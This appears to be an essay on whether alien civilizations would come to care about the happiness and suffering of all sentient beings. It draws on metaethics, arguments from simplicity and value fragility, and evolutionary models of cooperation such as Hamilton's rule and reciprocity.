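# Would other intelligent civilizations care about the happiness and suffering of all sentient beings?

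## What the question asks and how its answer could be measured

The question is whether other intelligent civilizations, if any exist, would care about the happiness and suffering of every being that can feel, or only about their own members, their own survival or something else. Some humans care about all such beings, including pigs and strangers, for those beings' own sake. This concern might arise repeatedly wherever intelligence appears, in both evolved species and artificial minds, or it might be peculiar to a few human cultures and not reappear if history ran again.

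No one has observed another civilization, so every argument about what others would care about relies on evolutionary theory, the record of human moral change, philosophical reasoning, or models of how civilizations would spread. Riché's *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (2025) quotes Anthony DiGiovanni's warning that the data consist of one sample, humanity. That sample is also not random, because anyone who asks whether other civilizations care about all sentient beings already lives in a civilization where somebody does.

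People have practical reasons for asking this question. Jim Buhler (2023), in *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value*, starts from estimates that a humanity spreading through space would eventually meet other expanding civilizations, and that these would fill the region if humanity did not. Their values would then affect whether a meeting led to cooperation or conflict, and whether humanity should concentrate on something the others would neglect. Human extinction would also be a smaller loss if other civilizations would use the same resources about as well. The answer also matters for evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), a proposal to promote the values of distant agents who reason as humans do, on the grounds that doing so is evidence that they do the same in return.

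### The value itself

Impartial welfarism is the view that happiness is good and suffering is bad for their own sake, that this is true for every sentient being, and that both count equally no matter who experiences them. A civilization could lack any one of these three beliefs. Sentience means the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad.

A species might keep its herds calm and comfortable only because frightened animals yield less. It would then value their comfort as a means, not as what philosophers call a terminal value, which is something an agent values for its own sake. An observer could test this by seeing whether the species still kept its herds comfortable after a drug made frightened animals yield just as much. A second species might count all its own citizens equally and count nobody else. A third might give some weight to every creature that feels, but only a hundredth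 as much to foreigners and animals as to its own kind. These last two cases show why the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *History of Utilitarianism* lists impartiality and inclusivity as separate features of classical utilitarianism.

Counting beings equally means giving the same weight to equal amounts of happiness or suffering, whoever feels them. A gnat could still matter much less than a person, because it may feel much less, if it feels anything.

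Impartial welfarism is a weaker view than utilitarianism. A utilitarian holds that one ought always to promote overall well-being, that the well-being of different individuals adds up to a total, and that nothing else is good in itself. (Philosophers often use "welfarism" alone for that last claim.) A civilization could hold impartial welfarism and also value knowledge or beauty for their own sake, or refuse to tell a lie that would increase total well-being. More civilizations could therefore count as holding the value, but they could hold it to different degrees. A civilization that spent a millionth of its wealth on relieving the suffering of outsiders, and the rest on cathedrals, would be a borderline case.

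Caring about the happiness and suffering of all sentient beings is easy to confuse with several other traits. The most familiar is kindness to one's own group, which can coexist with complete indifference to everyone outside it. Another is peaceful conduct. Two civilizations might keep a truce for ten million years because war would be too destructive, while each runs the equivalent of factory farms at home. A third is respect for others' preferences, which means letting them have what they want, even if they want monuments or a painful rite of passage rather than happiness. A machine that feels nothing could also have goals for others to respect. The last is fairness, which concerns how parties divide things and by what procedure. Ten powers could divide a galaxy among themselves with perfect fairness and leave nothing for the sentient creatures excluded from the negotiations.

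Agreement in practice can also be misleading evidence of shared values. *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), an essay on whether people will come to agree about what is good, grants that people with very different worldviews already agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy. But these goods are useful for almost any goal. Someone who thinks a good life consists of pleasure and someone who thinks it consists of getting what one wants will both build hospitals. If they had the technology to redesign minds, the first might aim for undifferentiated bliss with almost no desires, which the second might consider a poor sort of life. So a civilization's terminal values may become apparent only once it has the power to pursue them far beyond the goods that everyone wants.

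### Attractors and basins

An attractor is a state that a process tends to reach from many different starting points. Its basin is the set of starting points that lead to it. *Basin of attraction*, an entry in the Santa Fe Institute's Complexity Explorer glossary, compares such a basin to a drainage basin, where all surface water flows toward the lowest point. Rain from many hillsides can end up in the same lake, but two drops that land a metre apart can end up in different seas if a ridge separates them.

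In this analogy, the spot where a raindrop lands represents a civilization's biology and early history, the flow downhill represents whatever changes its values over time, and the lake represents impartial welfarism. The value is convergent if the lake's basin covers most of the land where rain falls, meaning that different histories tend to produce it. If the basin is small, the value is contingent, and whether a civilization arrives at it depends on details that could easily have been different.

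How many civilizations end up holding a value depends on both the size of its basin of attraction and where civilizations tend to start. Even a large basin draws in few civilizations if few start inside it. A value can also be common among actual civilizations even if it is rare among possible values. Forethought's essay gives the example of flight, which evolved more than once because natural selection repeatedly favored it, even though only a tiny fraction of possible genomes code for working wings. The values that civilizations converge on also need not be good ones.

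### Three places where convergence could come from

Civilizations might come to share values because evolution gave them similar starting points, because reflecting on their starting points led them to similar conclusions, or because later selection among civilizations favored certain values. Each possibility rests on a different kind of evidence.

If every biological species goes through natural selection, its starting values lean toward whatever helped its ancestors leave descendants. Two species on different planets might therefore resemble each other in this way even before either does any philosophy. Biology is the place to look for evidence about these starting values. A machine civilization that displaced its makers would instead start from whatever values its construction gave it, and those could vary much more widely than the values of evolved species.

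Reflection is the process by which an agent revises its values through learning, argument and removing inconsistencies. A species that starts out caring for its young may come to see no good reason to care only for them. But reflection can also make values diverge. Forethought compares it to a walk that is at least partly random. Two people who start at the same spot are still close after ten metres, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. On this picture, humans agree as much as they do partly because they have reflected so little. In the simplest random walk, with equal steps in random directions, the typical distance between two walkers grows with the square root of the number of steps, so a hundred times as many steps leaves them about ten times as far apart. If a steady pull draws both walkers toward the same point, the distance between them levels off instead. Whether reflection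 brings civilizations together therefore depends on whether anything in good reasoning pulls their values toward a common point, and in which direction.

Selection among civilizations can make some values more common even if no one changes their mind. Buhler's *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (2023) argues that some values promote expansion through space more than others and that, all else equal, these values will be more common among the civilizations that spread the most. (In this literature, "grabby" civilizations are those that spread through space and take control of the resources they reach.) Values that lead their holders to destroy themselves would disappear through a similar process.

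An argument about one of these processes can leave questions about the others unanswered. Buhler's *Predicting what future people value* (2023), which deals with humanity's descendants, lists what a long period of reflection might produce and which values selection would favour as separate research questions. The processes could also work against each other. Evolution might produce a narrow kindness and reflection might widen it to all sentient beings, but the civilizations that had widened it might then lose the competition for space to others that had never considered doing so.

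### What to count

Suppose that 1,000 civilizations exist, that 300 of them are welfarist in the sense defined above, and that each of the other 700 controls 50 times as many resources as each welfarist one. If each welfarist civilization has one unit of resources, the 300 have 300 units in total and the 700 have 35,000. Welfarist civilizations are then 30% of all civilizations but control only about 0.85% of the resources (300 out of 35,300 units).

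In general, if a fraction *p* of civilizations hold a value, and each of the others controls *k* times as many resources as each civilization that holds it, the holders' share of all resources is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*k*). If each welfarist civilization instead controlled 50 times as much as each of the others (*k* = 1/50), the same 300 would control more than 95% of all resources.

Counting individuals gives another figure if each welfarist civilization has ten billion members and each of the others has one billion, perhaps because a few large machine minds run the others. For simplicity, this assumes that every member shares its civilization's values.

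| What one counts | Welfarist civilizations | Other civilizations | Welfarist share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilizations | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Individuals | 3 trillion | 0.7 trillion | 81% |
| Units of resources | 300 | 35,000 | 0.85% |

Which of these counts is right depends on the purpose. To learn whether intelligence tends to lead to impartial welfarism, we should count civilizations, since each one that developed alone is something like a separate trial. Resources are the better count for predicting what will happen to most of the matter and energy in the universe. But the share of resources that welfarists control doesn't measure the share of happiness that exists, because civilizations indifferent to welfare may contain many happy or miserable beings as a by-product of their other activities. Riché therefore compares civilizations by the value they would produce per unit of resources,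 and treats the amount of resources they would control as a separate matter.

The assumption that all members agree is also unrealistic. When Forethought asks what fraction of people would aim at the good, it weights people by their power and takes seriously a fraction as small as one in a million. A small group can matter if the majority has little interest in what the group wants. In one of the essay's examples, most people are content to turn the Milky Way into a pleasant common-sense utopia, and a smaller group of utilitarians takes all the other galaxies within reach. A survey of that civilization's members would badly understate how much of its territory was used to promote welfare.

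The answer also depends on which civilizations are counted, so two people could agree on every fact and still give very different estimates of how common concern for all sentient beings is. Counting every species that ever had language and tools would include many that never left their planet. Counting only spacefaring civilizations would include only those that survived long enough to leave, and survival may depend on values.

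### A map of possible answers

People disagree about whether values would converge partly because they disagree about whether there is anything for values to converge on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) defines moral realists as holding that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of these claims are true. Traditional realism adds that the facts are objective, which the encyclopedia's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates with a diamond. The diamond is made of carbon whatever anyone thinks, but its value of $1,000 would fall if everyone thought it worth less. Here "moral realism" means the stronger view, that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. The stronger view is the relevant one for aliens because if the wrongness of cruelty depended on human attitudes, as the price of a diamond does, a species with other attitudes would have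 no special reason to think cruelty wrong.

Moral anti-realists deny that there are moral facts independent of minds. Some think that moral statements express feelings and so are neither true nor false. Others think that moral statements are meant to state facts but are never true, which is how an atheist sees claims about what God wants. The rest think that there are moral facts but that they depend on minds, as prices do.

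Wei Dai's *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* (2014) turns this debate into a list of six ways the universe might be. Dai finds all six plausible and does not choose among them. The list covers what beings value, and Dai explicitly excludes cases where they bargain to merge their preferences.

1. There are facts about what everyone should value, and species that manage to build intergalactic civilizations tend to discover them. Most intelligent beings end up with similar preferences. Now and then a mind appears that wants only to make paperclips, but such minds stay minor or lose out to more sophisticated ones. Dai labels this realist and internalist.
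2. The facts exist, and most intelligent beings have a part of the mind that can discover them and find them motivating, but that part does not have full control. When these beings become fully rational, or build rational successors, the resulting values are a compromise: a shared moral component plus whatever else each species happened to want. This is realist and externalist.
3. No facts settle what everyone should value, but there are facts about how a being should turn its emotions, drives and circular preferences into consistent ones. The label is relativist.
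4. Those facts do not exist either. A being can only think about what it wants until it makes up its mind, in a way that depends on its psychology. Each individual's reflection does at least settle in one place, which the individual can call its real values. This is subjectivist.
5. Reflection does not settle even for one individual. Where it ends depends on the order in which someone meets the arguments, or on a cup of coffee beforehand. Agents that are already rational still have real values. Dai calls this moral anti-realist.
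6. There are no facts about what anyone should do or value, including facts about what is rational. No theory of decision beats every other in every situation, and there is no agreed way to pick a winner. This is normative anti-realist.

The labels "externalist" and "relativist" can mislead here. An internalist thinks that sincerely judging something wrong necessarily gives a person some motive to avoid it, and an externalist denies this. "Externalist" fits the divided minds on Dai's list only loosely, since part of each mind does find the moral facts motivating. A relativist need not be an anti-realist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, what is right could vary from group to group as a matter of objective fact. Dai's relativist alternative is somewhat similar, in that the rules for becoming consistent are the same for everyone, but beings that start from different drives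 can follow them correctly and end with different values.

On Dai's first alternative, nearly all intelligent beings would arrive at the same values. On the subjectivist alternative, each individual would arrive at definite values, but nothing guarantees that any two would share them. If something as minor as coffee can decide the outcome, a small difference in circumstances could lead anyone to different values.

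None of the six mentions happiness or suffering. The facts about what everyone should value might concern honour, knowledge or the survival of one's line. For realism to lead to widespread impartial welfarism, the facts must exist, civilizations must find them, the facts must favour impartial welfarism, and civilizations must act accordingly. If each of these conditions had a 70% chance of holding given the ones before it (a figure chosen only for illustration), the chance of all four holding would be about 24%. Civilizations might not find the facts even if realism is true, because everyone can be wrong about facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks.

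Some other routes to shared values don't require moral facts. For example, if natural selection gave most intelligent species similar social emotions, their values could overlap widely even if the bleakest of Dai's alternatives were true. For people who find talk of moral facts confused, Forethought suggests predicting instead whether humans, aliens and AI systems with very different starting views would reach the same ethical views under the right conditions, or whether only beings that start close together would. Whether the person asking would endorse those views is a separate question.

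## Whether a simple value is a widely shared one

Civilizations that never meet might still arrive at the same value because it is simple. "More happiness and less suffering, for everyone" takes seven words, while a full account of Victorian manners would fill many books, and we wouldn't expect another civilization to reproduce those manners. It seems that many different histories could produce such a simple value, with or without moral facts to guide them.

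The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The processes that give civilizations their values reach values with short descriptions more often than values with long ones.
2. Impartial welfarism has a short description.
3. So impartial welfarism should arise in many civilizations, whatever their biology and early history.

If this is right, many different starting points lead to values with short descriptions. No one can check that against other civilizations, so the argument has to rest on facts about descriptions and searches, and on a guess about how civilizations acquire their values.

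### Minsky's search through small machines

In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, made a similar case about ideas in general. He argued that humans and aliens could converse if both wanted to, because minds that evolve separately will arrive at some of the same ideas.

Part of the case came from an experiment by Minsky and a student, Daniel Bobrow. They set out to list all Turing machines, starting with those that had the fewest rules, and to see what each one did. A Turing machine is a minimal model of a computer, a finite set of rules for reading and writing symbols on a tape. The number of machines grows exponentially with the number of rules, so they did not get far. Of the first few thousand, some stopped, many erased their input, and most fell into a loop. The few that did anything interesting all counted,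 by repeatedly making a string of symbols one symbol longer. Minsky concluded that a machine that counted in a similar but different way would have to be much more complicated, so a mind searching through simple processes would find ordinary counting many times before it found the alternative.

Minsky argued that when relatively simple processes produce two similar things, those things tend to be identical. He called this the sparseness principle. It holds because a small set of rules can generate enormously many consequences, but most conceivable sets of consequences can't be generated by a small set of rules. If someone slightly changes the consequences, usually no equally simple rules will produce the changed version. For example, if someone decides that 139 and 145 are the same number, then 6 equals 0, 4 plus 5 equals 3, and the system no longer works for counting.

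Aliens could miss impartial welfarism more easily than arithmetic, because one part of it can be changed without contradicting the rest. A view that counts everyone except fish, or counts foreigners at half weight, is still consistent and takes only slightly longer to state. Many humans hold something like it.

Minsky expected most minds to share arithmetic and ideas like objects, causes, goals and enough economics to arrange a trade. These are tools for solving problems with limited time, space and materials, and a mind needs them whatever it wants. Minsky did not claim that aliens would also share human moral values, and an alien could have all of these tools without caring about anybody's welfare. Even the concept of suffering may be such a tool, since knowing that an animal is in pain helps to predict what it will do next, and a torturer needs the concept at least as much as a nurse does.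 Minsky also called the arguments very weak, and expected sparseness to fail for complicated things, which can have all kinds of variations.

### Counting the bits

A value's Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it in a chosen programming language. A more exact form of the first premise gives each value a weight proportional to 2^−*K*. Tossing a coin for each bit would produce any particular *K*-bit program with probability 2^−*K*, so each extra bit halves the chance.

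Suppose that impartial welfarism takes 300 bits to state in some language and a rival value takes 320. The rival gets 1/2^20 of the weight, about a millionth, even though 20 bits is only two and a half characters of ordinary computer text, at eight bits per character. If civilizations drew their values at random with these weights, very short values would be overwhelmingly more likely than any particular longer one.

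A simple value may be more likely than any particular complex one, but there are more complex values. Suppose that welfarism with one exception, such as excluding fish or foreigners or giving some group half weight, takes ten more bits to describe than the pure version. Ten bits can encode 1,024 different exceptions. If each extra bit halves a value's probability, each variant is 1/1,024 as likely as the pure version, and all the variants together are as likely as the pure version. Impartial welfarism could therefore be the most likely single value of its kind even if half of the civilizations with a value of that kind make an exception.

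### Short in which language?

*K* depends on the choice of language, but a theorem limits how much. For any two general-purpose programming languages, there is a constant *c* such that the shortest descriptions of the same thing never differ by more than *c* bits, because a program written in one language can run in the other with a translator added at the front. The constant hardly matters for descriptions that run to millions of bits, but it could matter more than anything else for a value that might take a few hundred. A translator can easily take thousands of bits, and a difference of only 20 bits changed the odds by a factor of a million. Two languages can rank the same two values in opposite orders, each giving astronomical odds in favor of the value it ranks as simpler.

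A creature that feels pain, for example, can define "suffering" as "states like this one", using its own pain as the sample. A definition in terms of particles and fields would have to specify which arrangements of matter feel bad, and nobody knows how to write that. Minsky warned that introspection is no guide to which ideas are simple. Standing on two feet feels easy only because the brain machinery that does it has little contact with the parts that think. "Suffering" may feel simple for the same reason.

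Pointing at one's own experience may not pick out a single kind of thing, either. In *Better Futures*, an essay series written partly with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) cites the philosopher Derek Parfit's observation that satisfying a great thirst, listening to music, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy share no distinctive quality. If that is right, a description of happiness might have to be a long list. One could shorten it by defining good experiences as those a creature feels driven to seek and bad ones as those it feels driven to avoid. This definition would fit aliens as easily as humans. MacAskill finds it interesting but thinks it doesn't ensure agreement. Many people value intense exercise and sad films, an addict can crave a drug without thinking the experience worth having, and researchers have induced mice to desire painful stimuli.

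Even if a creature with feelings can refer to suffering briefly, it can refer to other values just as briefly. "Less of this feeling for me" is probably shorter than "less of this feeling for everyone", because it doesn't require recognising the feeling in someone else. "More suffering" is as short as "less suffering", give or take one bit for the sign. A preference for short descriptions alone therefore gives cruelty about as much weight as kindness, and favouring one over the other takes some further reason. One candidate is that feeling pain gives a creature evidence that pain is bad. For a mind with no feelings to refer to, "make more copies of this" or "gather as much energy as possible" may be far shorter than anything that mentions experience, and bacteria already copy themselves without any concept of experience.

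So the second premise holds, at best, for minds that already feel. Even for them, impartial welfarism is probably not the simplest value.

### Where civilizations get their values

The first premise is also doubtful, because coin tosses are a poor model of how living things acquire their values. Natural selection modifies existing traits and keeps those that help organisms leave descendants, and a mix of separate urges can do that as well as a simple principle. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, describes human moral intuitions as messy, thinks this makes evolutionary sense, and expects the same of other civilizations. Minsky thought that evolution, despite its accidents, tends to find relatively simple solutions first at every stage. Both could be right, because Minsky was describing mental mechanisms, such as memory or the ability to break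 a problem into parts, and simple mechanisms can serve a messy set of values.

Oesterheld's paper, which set out the proposal now known as ECL, is one of the few works on how to find out what distant civilizations value. It describes two main methods, neither of which uses description length. One is to study humans, especially those who accept the paper's reasoning about cooperation, as a small sample. The other is to study the processes that create and select values, including biological evolution, culture and the transition to artificial minds, and work out what they would produce elsewhere. Oesterheld suggests combining the two by starting with an attitude that humans have and asking whether those processes favour it systematically or whether humans have it by coincidence. The danger is that people will invent a story about why their favourite value had to evolve. Oesterheld claims only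 "at least weak evidence" about what distant agents want.

Oesterheld cites psychological research showing that people tend to think about distant things abstractly, keeping the central features and dropping the details. Other civilizations are very distant, so values concerning them might be simpler than everyday values, and more alike from species to species. In a 2013 study that Oesterheld discusses, Bain and colleagues asked people to imagine society in 2050 after some change, such as legal marijuana or many more atheists. People's support for the change today depended most reliably on whether they thought it would make future people more caring and moral. Expected effects on crime, poverty and technological progress mattered only in a few contexts or not at all.

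That is a fairly simple ideal for a distant society, but it concerns character rather than happiness. The researchers didn't ask how happy people would be overall, so participants may have been using kindness as a stand-in for welfare. If they weren't, abstract thinking simplified their values into something other than impartial welfarism.

### Whether reflection simplifies values

Simplicity may count for more once creatures start to argue about what they value. A stranger might ask a woman who cares only about the people in her village why a child across the river matters less. If she can't find a reason, she may drop the exception, much as physicists try to remove unexplained exceptions from their theories. Her principle then gets shorter, and after enough conversations like this, "everyone in my village" could become "everyone".

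She could also restore consistency by deciding that nobody matters except herself. And even people who prefer simple principles can end up with different ones. MacAskill compares extending familiar moral judgements to drawing a curve through a handful of points, because many curves pass through the same points and then go in wildly different directions. The points are a creature's intuitions about ordinary cases. Aliens would presumably start with different points, so even if every species settled on a simple principle, it might not be the same one.

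Beings can also differ in how much they care about simplicity. Forethought's essay on convergence, part of MacAskill's series, points out that people must settle how to reflect as well as what to conclude. They must decide how much weight to give simplicity against their first intuitions, which arguments to find persuasive, how to resolve conflicts among their own wishes, and how far from their starting point they are willing to go. Partly for this reason, the essay describes reflection as a random walk on which people drift apart. Technology could make the walk much longer. Some people might remain biological humans while others upload and rewrite their minds, and people might consult AI advisers with different training and personalities.

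A shared taste for simplicity could act as the steady pull that keeps such walkers together. Suppose two of them take random one-metre steps forward or back along a line. After 10,000 steps, they are typically about 140 metres apart. If a pull moves each walker 1% of the way back toward the point that represents the simplest principle before each step, the typical distance levels off at about 10 metres, however long they walk. (For a pull of fraction *a* per step, the root-mean-square distance in metres levels off at √(2 / (1 − (1 − *a*)²)).) Even a weak pull makes a large difference, provided it draws everyone toward the same place. But it never brings the walkers to exactly the same spot, and 10 metres may or may not be close enough.

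### How exact a match must be

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, thinks that a near miss can be worth almost nothing. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Value is Fragile*, claimed this of any future without "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". (Metamorals are, roughly, the standards by which people revise their morals.)

The Alignment Forum's short reference entry *Complexity of value* distinguishes two theses behind the claim. The complexity thesis is that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity (*K*), so they can't be summed up in a few simple rules. The fragility thesis is that losing even a small part of the rules that make up human values could lead to results most people would find unacceptable. Similarly, dialing nine digits of a friend's ten-digit phone number correctly doesn't reach someone who is 90% similar to that friend. In Yudkowsky's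 best-known example, a mind with nearly all human values but no sense of boredom might find the single best experience and replay it forever.

The LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* makes the reverse of the simplicity argument, reasoning that an AI with randomly chosen goals is very unlikely to have human values because they take so long to describe. The same would be true of random aliens. But this argument is about everything that humans value, including novelty, friendship and beauty. Impartial welfarism is only one part of that, and its description may be much shorter. A civilization could hold it and share almost no other values with humans. For example, if its members thought that happiness was just pleasant experience, they might see nothing wrong with replaying the best moment forever.

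Oesterheld agrees that human values are fragile, but less so than Yudkowsky claims. Replaying one happy moment forever would be dull, but Oesterheld would far prefer that to a future of misery with nothing good in it. So two futures that both leave out important human values can differ enormously in worth. Oesterheld concedes that this judgement may come from personally prioritizing the prevention of suffering, and that other people, or other evolved species, might not share it.

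Oesterheld also points out that how much it matters if we slightly misjudge another civilization's values depends on where everyone else's values lie. If the values of evolved species form small clusters separated by gaps, someone who slightly misjudges the values of the cluster they are trying to benefit will benefit nobody. If the values fill a single compact region, the same mistake will benefit some other civilization instead. Human values do form clusters around religions, nations and political camps, but some of the gaps look like accidents of history. Few people on Earth hold a mixture of the Bible's moral views and the Quran's, but on another planet, a counterpart of the Bible might have required a month of fasting, as the Quran does.

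### What impartial welfarism leaves open

A principle can be short because it leaves open many details that a moral view must settle. These details are the view's free parameters. MacAskill and Moorhouse use them to argue that even people who seem to agree completely may not agree enough.

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two people who both come to accept classical utilitarianism, which equates well-being with pleasure. To agree on what to do with a galaxy, the two would have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences contain the most of it, and what sizes and types of brain or other physical structure produce it most efficiently. The candidates include experiences that no one has ever had. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that the value of experiences per unit of resources is probably fat-tailed, meaning that a few are far better than nearly all the others. Most experiences would then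 produce less than half as much value as the best one would with the same resources. If the two utilitarians picked different experiences, each could think that the other was wasting most of the galaxy. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that if there are no moral facts to guide the two, expecting them to agree is like expecting two people to pick the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

Impartial welfarism is looser than classical utilitarianism, so it leaves at least as much open. These are six of its free parameters, each with two possible answers:

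| Free parameter | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who is sentient | Only animals with brains | Some computer programs too |
| Which experiences are best | Unbroken, undifferentiated bliss | The varied pleasures of an active life |
| Suffering against happiness | An hour of bliss makes up for an hour of agony | Only a hundred hours of bliss would |
| Population size | Add up all welfare, so more happy lives are better | Count only welfare above a threshold, so fewer and better lives can win |
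| Copies | A second, identical happy mind doubles the value | It adds nothing |
| Length of lives | Many brief lives are as good as one long one | Each death is an extra loss |

A disagreement in just one row can turn a very good outcome into one worse than an empty galaxy. Suppose that a civilization devotes 99% of its resources to happiness and the other 1% goes into suffering. If the two count equally, the result has 98% of the greatest possible value (0.99 − 0.01). If suffering counts a hundred times as much, the total is slightly below zero (0.99 − 1.00). MacAskill uses the same figures to show the danger of threats between groups with different values. He tentatively gives suffering four to ten times the weight of happiness, which would put the result between 89% and 95%.

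If two civilizations have a one-half chance of matching on each row, and the rows are independent, the chance that they match on all six is (1/2)^6, or 1 in 64. The chance of a complete match falls quickly as rows are added, but the figure depends entirely on the assumptions. If each row had ten equally likely answers, the chance would be one in a million. If something drew civilizations toward the same answers, so that they had a 90% chance of matching on each row, the chance of a complete match would be 53%. The rows probably aren't independent either. A civilization that simply adds up welfare across individuals will probably count copies as well. If the six rows form three such pairs, and a match on one row of a pair makes a match on the other 80% likely, the chance of a complete match rises from 1 in 64 to about 1 in 16.

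How much value a mismatch destroys depends on how the parts of a good future combine. In a toy model, MacAskill and Moorhouse treat the value of the future as the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With *N* factors the expected value is 2^−*N*, so with five it is about 3% of the maximum, even though the average factor is 0.5. A future that scores near zero on one factor is nearly worthless however well it does on the others, which illustrates the fragility thesis. If the value of the future were the average of the five factors instead, the expected value would be 50%, and failing completely on one factor would lose at most a fifth of the maximum. Some factors plausibly multiply, since a civilization of machines that feel nothing contains no happiness, however many machines there are. Others seem closer to additive, since a galaxy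 with both happy beings and miserable ones could keep the first group and help the second.

The free-parameter argument counts against agreement among humans as much as agreement with aliens. Forethought's essay argues that two outcomes are more plausible than the common view that humans would agree with one another after enough reflection while aliens and AI systems would not. Either hardly anyone converges, or humans, aliens and AI systems often do. If the target is as narrow as MacAskill and Moorhouse think, a shared human nature isn't precise enough to bring all humans to it. Anything that did, such as much stronger arguments for one view or something in the nature of experience itself, would probably work on other minds too.

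### When rough agreement is enough

Two civilizations could disagree on every row of the table and still agree that agony is bad no matter who feels it. Neither would want to torture prisoners for fun, and both would see a point in rescuing a species from a painful plague. The exact value of a second copy or the ideal size of a population hardly matters to these choices. Many more value systems include this judgement about agony than match impartial welfarism in every detail, so civilizations would reach it more often than any single precise version of welfarism. But they might instead settle on "agony is bad when it happens to me", which is at least as short.

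How closely a civilization's values must match ours depends on what it is deciding. A rough match is enough to avoid most harms, but it may lose most of the value when a civilization is trying to fill a galaxy with the best possible experiences, at least if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right about the fat tail. Aliens would therefore need to agree with us much less closely to avoid being cruel than to use the universe as well as humans might.

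Disagreement about who is sentient can undermine even rough agreement about suffering. A civilization might sincerely believe that agony is terrible for anyone who feels it, but also that software cannot feel. If it were wrong about software, it could run a trillion suffering programs without thinking it had harmed anyone.

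## How evolution produces cooperation, and when cooperation becomes concern for others

Concern for every being that can feel presumably grows out of some narrower concern, which in an evolved species comes from natural selection. Selection spreads traits that help their carriers leave descendants, but biologists have worked out several conditions under which helping others also spreads. These conditions are mathematical, so they should hold wherever organisms inherit traits and compete. It is harder to say when creatures that cooperate also come to care about each other, and the only evidence comes from Earth.

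### Four ways that helping others can pay

Suppose an animal shares food and, as a result, raises one fewer offspring while the recipient raises four more. The cost, *c*, is 1 and the benefit, *b*, is 4.

If the recipient is a relative, the animal may be helping copies of its own genes. Relatedness, *r*, is the fraction of genes two animals share by descent. In species that inherit genes as humans do, it is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. Under Hamilton's rule, as *Evolution of Cooperation* explains, selection favours helping a relative when *rb* > *c*. For a sibling, *rb* is 2, more than the cost of 1, so helping spreads. For a cousin, it is only 0.5, so helping at the same cost dies out. Biologists call this process kin selection.

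Unrelated animals can benefit by taking turns helping each other. An animal that plays tit-for-tat helps at the first meeting and then copies whatever its partner did last time. *Traffic Games*, a paper that applies the theory to drivers on freeways, compares this strategy with that of a cheat, which never helps. The key quantity in the comparison is *w*, the chance of meeting the same partner again. Two tit-for-tat players meet 1/(1 − *w*) times on average, and each gains 3 per meeting (*b* = 4 received minus *c* = 1 given). A cheat gets 4 from a tit-for-tat player once and nothing after that. If *w* is 0.9, tit-for-tat gains 30 and cheating gains 4. If *w* is 0.1, tit-for-tat gains only about 3.3, so cheating is better. The two strategies break even when *w* = *c*/*b*, which is 1/4 here. Even above that point, a lone tit-for-tat player among cheats loses 1 at every first meeting, so reciprocity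 needs a cluster of reciprocators to get started.

Helping can also benefit the helper if other animals learn about it. Suppose cooperators know a cheat's reputation with probability *q*, and refuse to help it when they do. Under the payoffs in *Dynamic utility*, a paper on the evolution of cooperation, a cheat among cooperators earns 4 × (1 − *q*) on average, while a cooperator earns 3. The cheat does better if *q* is 0.1 (3.6 against 3) but worse if *q* is 0.5 (2 against 3). The break-even value of *q* is again *c*/*b*, which is 0.25 here.

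Reputation also requires a rule about who deserves a bad name. *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) simulated the evolution of such rules. The rule that emerged gives a good reputation to those who help the good or refuse to help the bad, and a bad reputation to those who do the opposite. Under this rule, people get a bad name whenever they help someone disreputable, so a reputation system that rewards helping may also punish those who help everyone.

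Finally, groups of helpers may outcompete groups of cheats, even though a cheat does better than the helpers in its own group. In the simple model in *Dynamic utility*, with *m* groups of at most *n* members, helping can persist if *b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m*. In our example, *b*/*c* is 4. That is enough with 20 groups of ten, where *b*/*c* must be more than 1.5, but not with two groups of ten, where it must be more than 6.

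None of the four mechanisms directly favours helping a stranger from another species who is not a relative, will never return, has no reputation and belongs to no allied group. If a civilization cares about such strangers, its concern must have spread beyond the cases in which evolution directly favoured helping.

### What would carry over to other planets

Arik Kershenbaum, a zoologist at Cambridge, thinks that any complex aliens must have evolved. In an interview with Nautilus, *Life Beyond Human Has to Play by the Rules* (2021), he argues that complexity has to build up in steps, and that natural selection is the only known process that keeps the useful steps and discards the rest. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, *Why Extraterrestrial Life May Not Seem Entirely Alien* (2021), he adds that organisms on any planet will cooperate if both sides benefit.

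Kershenbaum is less sure about kin selection, because nobody knows how aliens inherit their traits. If a species reproduced by cloning, *r* would be 1 and Hamilton's rule would favour any act with *b* > *c*, so its members might sacrifice themselves for each other as readily as the cells of a body do. But the anthropologist Jerome Barkow points out in a chapter of Vakoch's *Extraterrestrial Altruism* (2014) that kin altruism will not evolve if the young scatter at birth and cannot recognise their relatives.

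The parts of any alien with specialised organs probably cooperate a great deal. On Earth, the largest jumps in complexity came when units that had reproduced separately began to reproduce only together. Genes joined into genomes, cells into bodies, and insects into colonies. Such a union lasts only if something removes nearly all conflict between the parts. An animal's body, for example, starts from a single cell, so its cells share the same genes, and a liver cell loses nothing by helping the sperm or eggs pass them on. Slime moulds instead form bodies from cells that may be unrelated, so cheats can spread among them, and slime moulds have never evolved more than a limited division of labour.

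Barkow argues that any species that contacts us must cooperate and pass knowledge down the generations, because no individual could acquire all the knowledge needed to build an interstellar transmitter. Barkow thinks such a species will probably practise reciprocity, and may have something like a sense of justice for dealing with those who don't return favours. This is plausible for a species of individuals with competing interests. But in a single enormous colony of close relatives, kin selection alone might produce enough cooperation to build the transmitter, without any need for a sense of justice.

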